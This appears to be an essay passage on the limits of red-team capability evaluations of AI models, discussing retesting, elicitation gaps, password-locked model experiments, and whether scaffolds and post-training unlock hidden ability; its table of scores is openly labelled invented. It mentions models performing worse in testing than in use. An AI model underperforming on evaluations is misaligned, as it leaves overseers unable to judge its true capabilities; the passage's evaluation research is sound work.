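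A red team's test can bound what attackers will be able to do with a model only if the model and its surroundings stay fixed. No red team can match several years of work by the entire machine learning research community, so a test today can't bound what people will be able to do with techniques that haven't been published yet. The developer can either forecast those improvements or monitor them and repeat the test at intervals. Each repeated test is again a fair comparison, because the red team can read the same published papers that attackers learn from.

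Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result, as it can for a model on its own secure servers but not for published or stolen weights.

The test can also fail because the model performs worse in testing than in use. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can correct this, but even skilled people may demonstrate a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to imitate people might lower their results. Experiments with password-locked models show only whether elicitation can recover performance that researchers have already seen, so they can't settle how much ability a test misses.

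### How much room is left

Some evidence suggests that testers still greatly underestimate current models. Two notes and a restart roughly doubled agents' scores in Fulcrum Research's poetry task, and UK AISI found that scores had not levelled off at the largest budget it tested. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 also shows that a model can perform far below what its pretraining allows, even after its developer has post-trained it.

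Other evidence suggests that little room for improvement remains after competent post-training. METR's work on GPT-4 added no statistically significant gain to what OpenAI had already achieved, and commercial coding products showed no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds. Developers have strong commercial reasons to find the easy improvements first. Goemans and colleagues consider a related objection, that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. They accept that the most striking systems were built on leading models, including Google's Big Sleep, a system that found a previously unknown security flaw. They reply that cheap gains still let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest attainable level stays the same.

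Much of this disagreement arises from comparing different kinds of help. METR tried to improve a finished model from outside, on tasks where its agents had stopped benefiting from more tokens. OpenAI produced o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which few others could afford. o3's success doesn't show that better prompting could have made GPT-4o as capable.

A direct test would measure the same unchanged model each year with the newest methods, on tasks that nobody has used for tuning. Lifland and colleagues call for experiments of this kind, with many combinations of techniques applied to the same base model. Repeating the measurement at the old budget would help separate the effect of better methods from that of higher spending. These results are invented.

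| Help | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 methods and budget | 30% | 50% |
| 2026 methods, 2025 budget | 33% | 58% |
| 2026 methods, ten times the budget | 40% | 75% |

A year of new methods adds only 3 points to the older model at the same budget, but 8 points to the newer model. The smaller gain would support the view that the older model had little room left to improve, but an allowance based on it would be too small for the newer model. Goemans and colleagues expect complex agent systems to add more as models improve, and simple tools and prompts to add less.

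Until someone publishes results like these for leading models, a forecaster should probably allow for only small gains from new prompts on short tasks, and considerably larger gains on long tasks where scores still rise with the budget. The allowance should be largest when someone with access to the weights can afford large-scale reinforcement learning.
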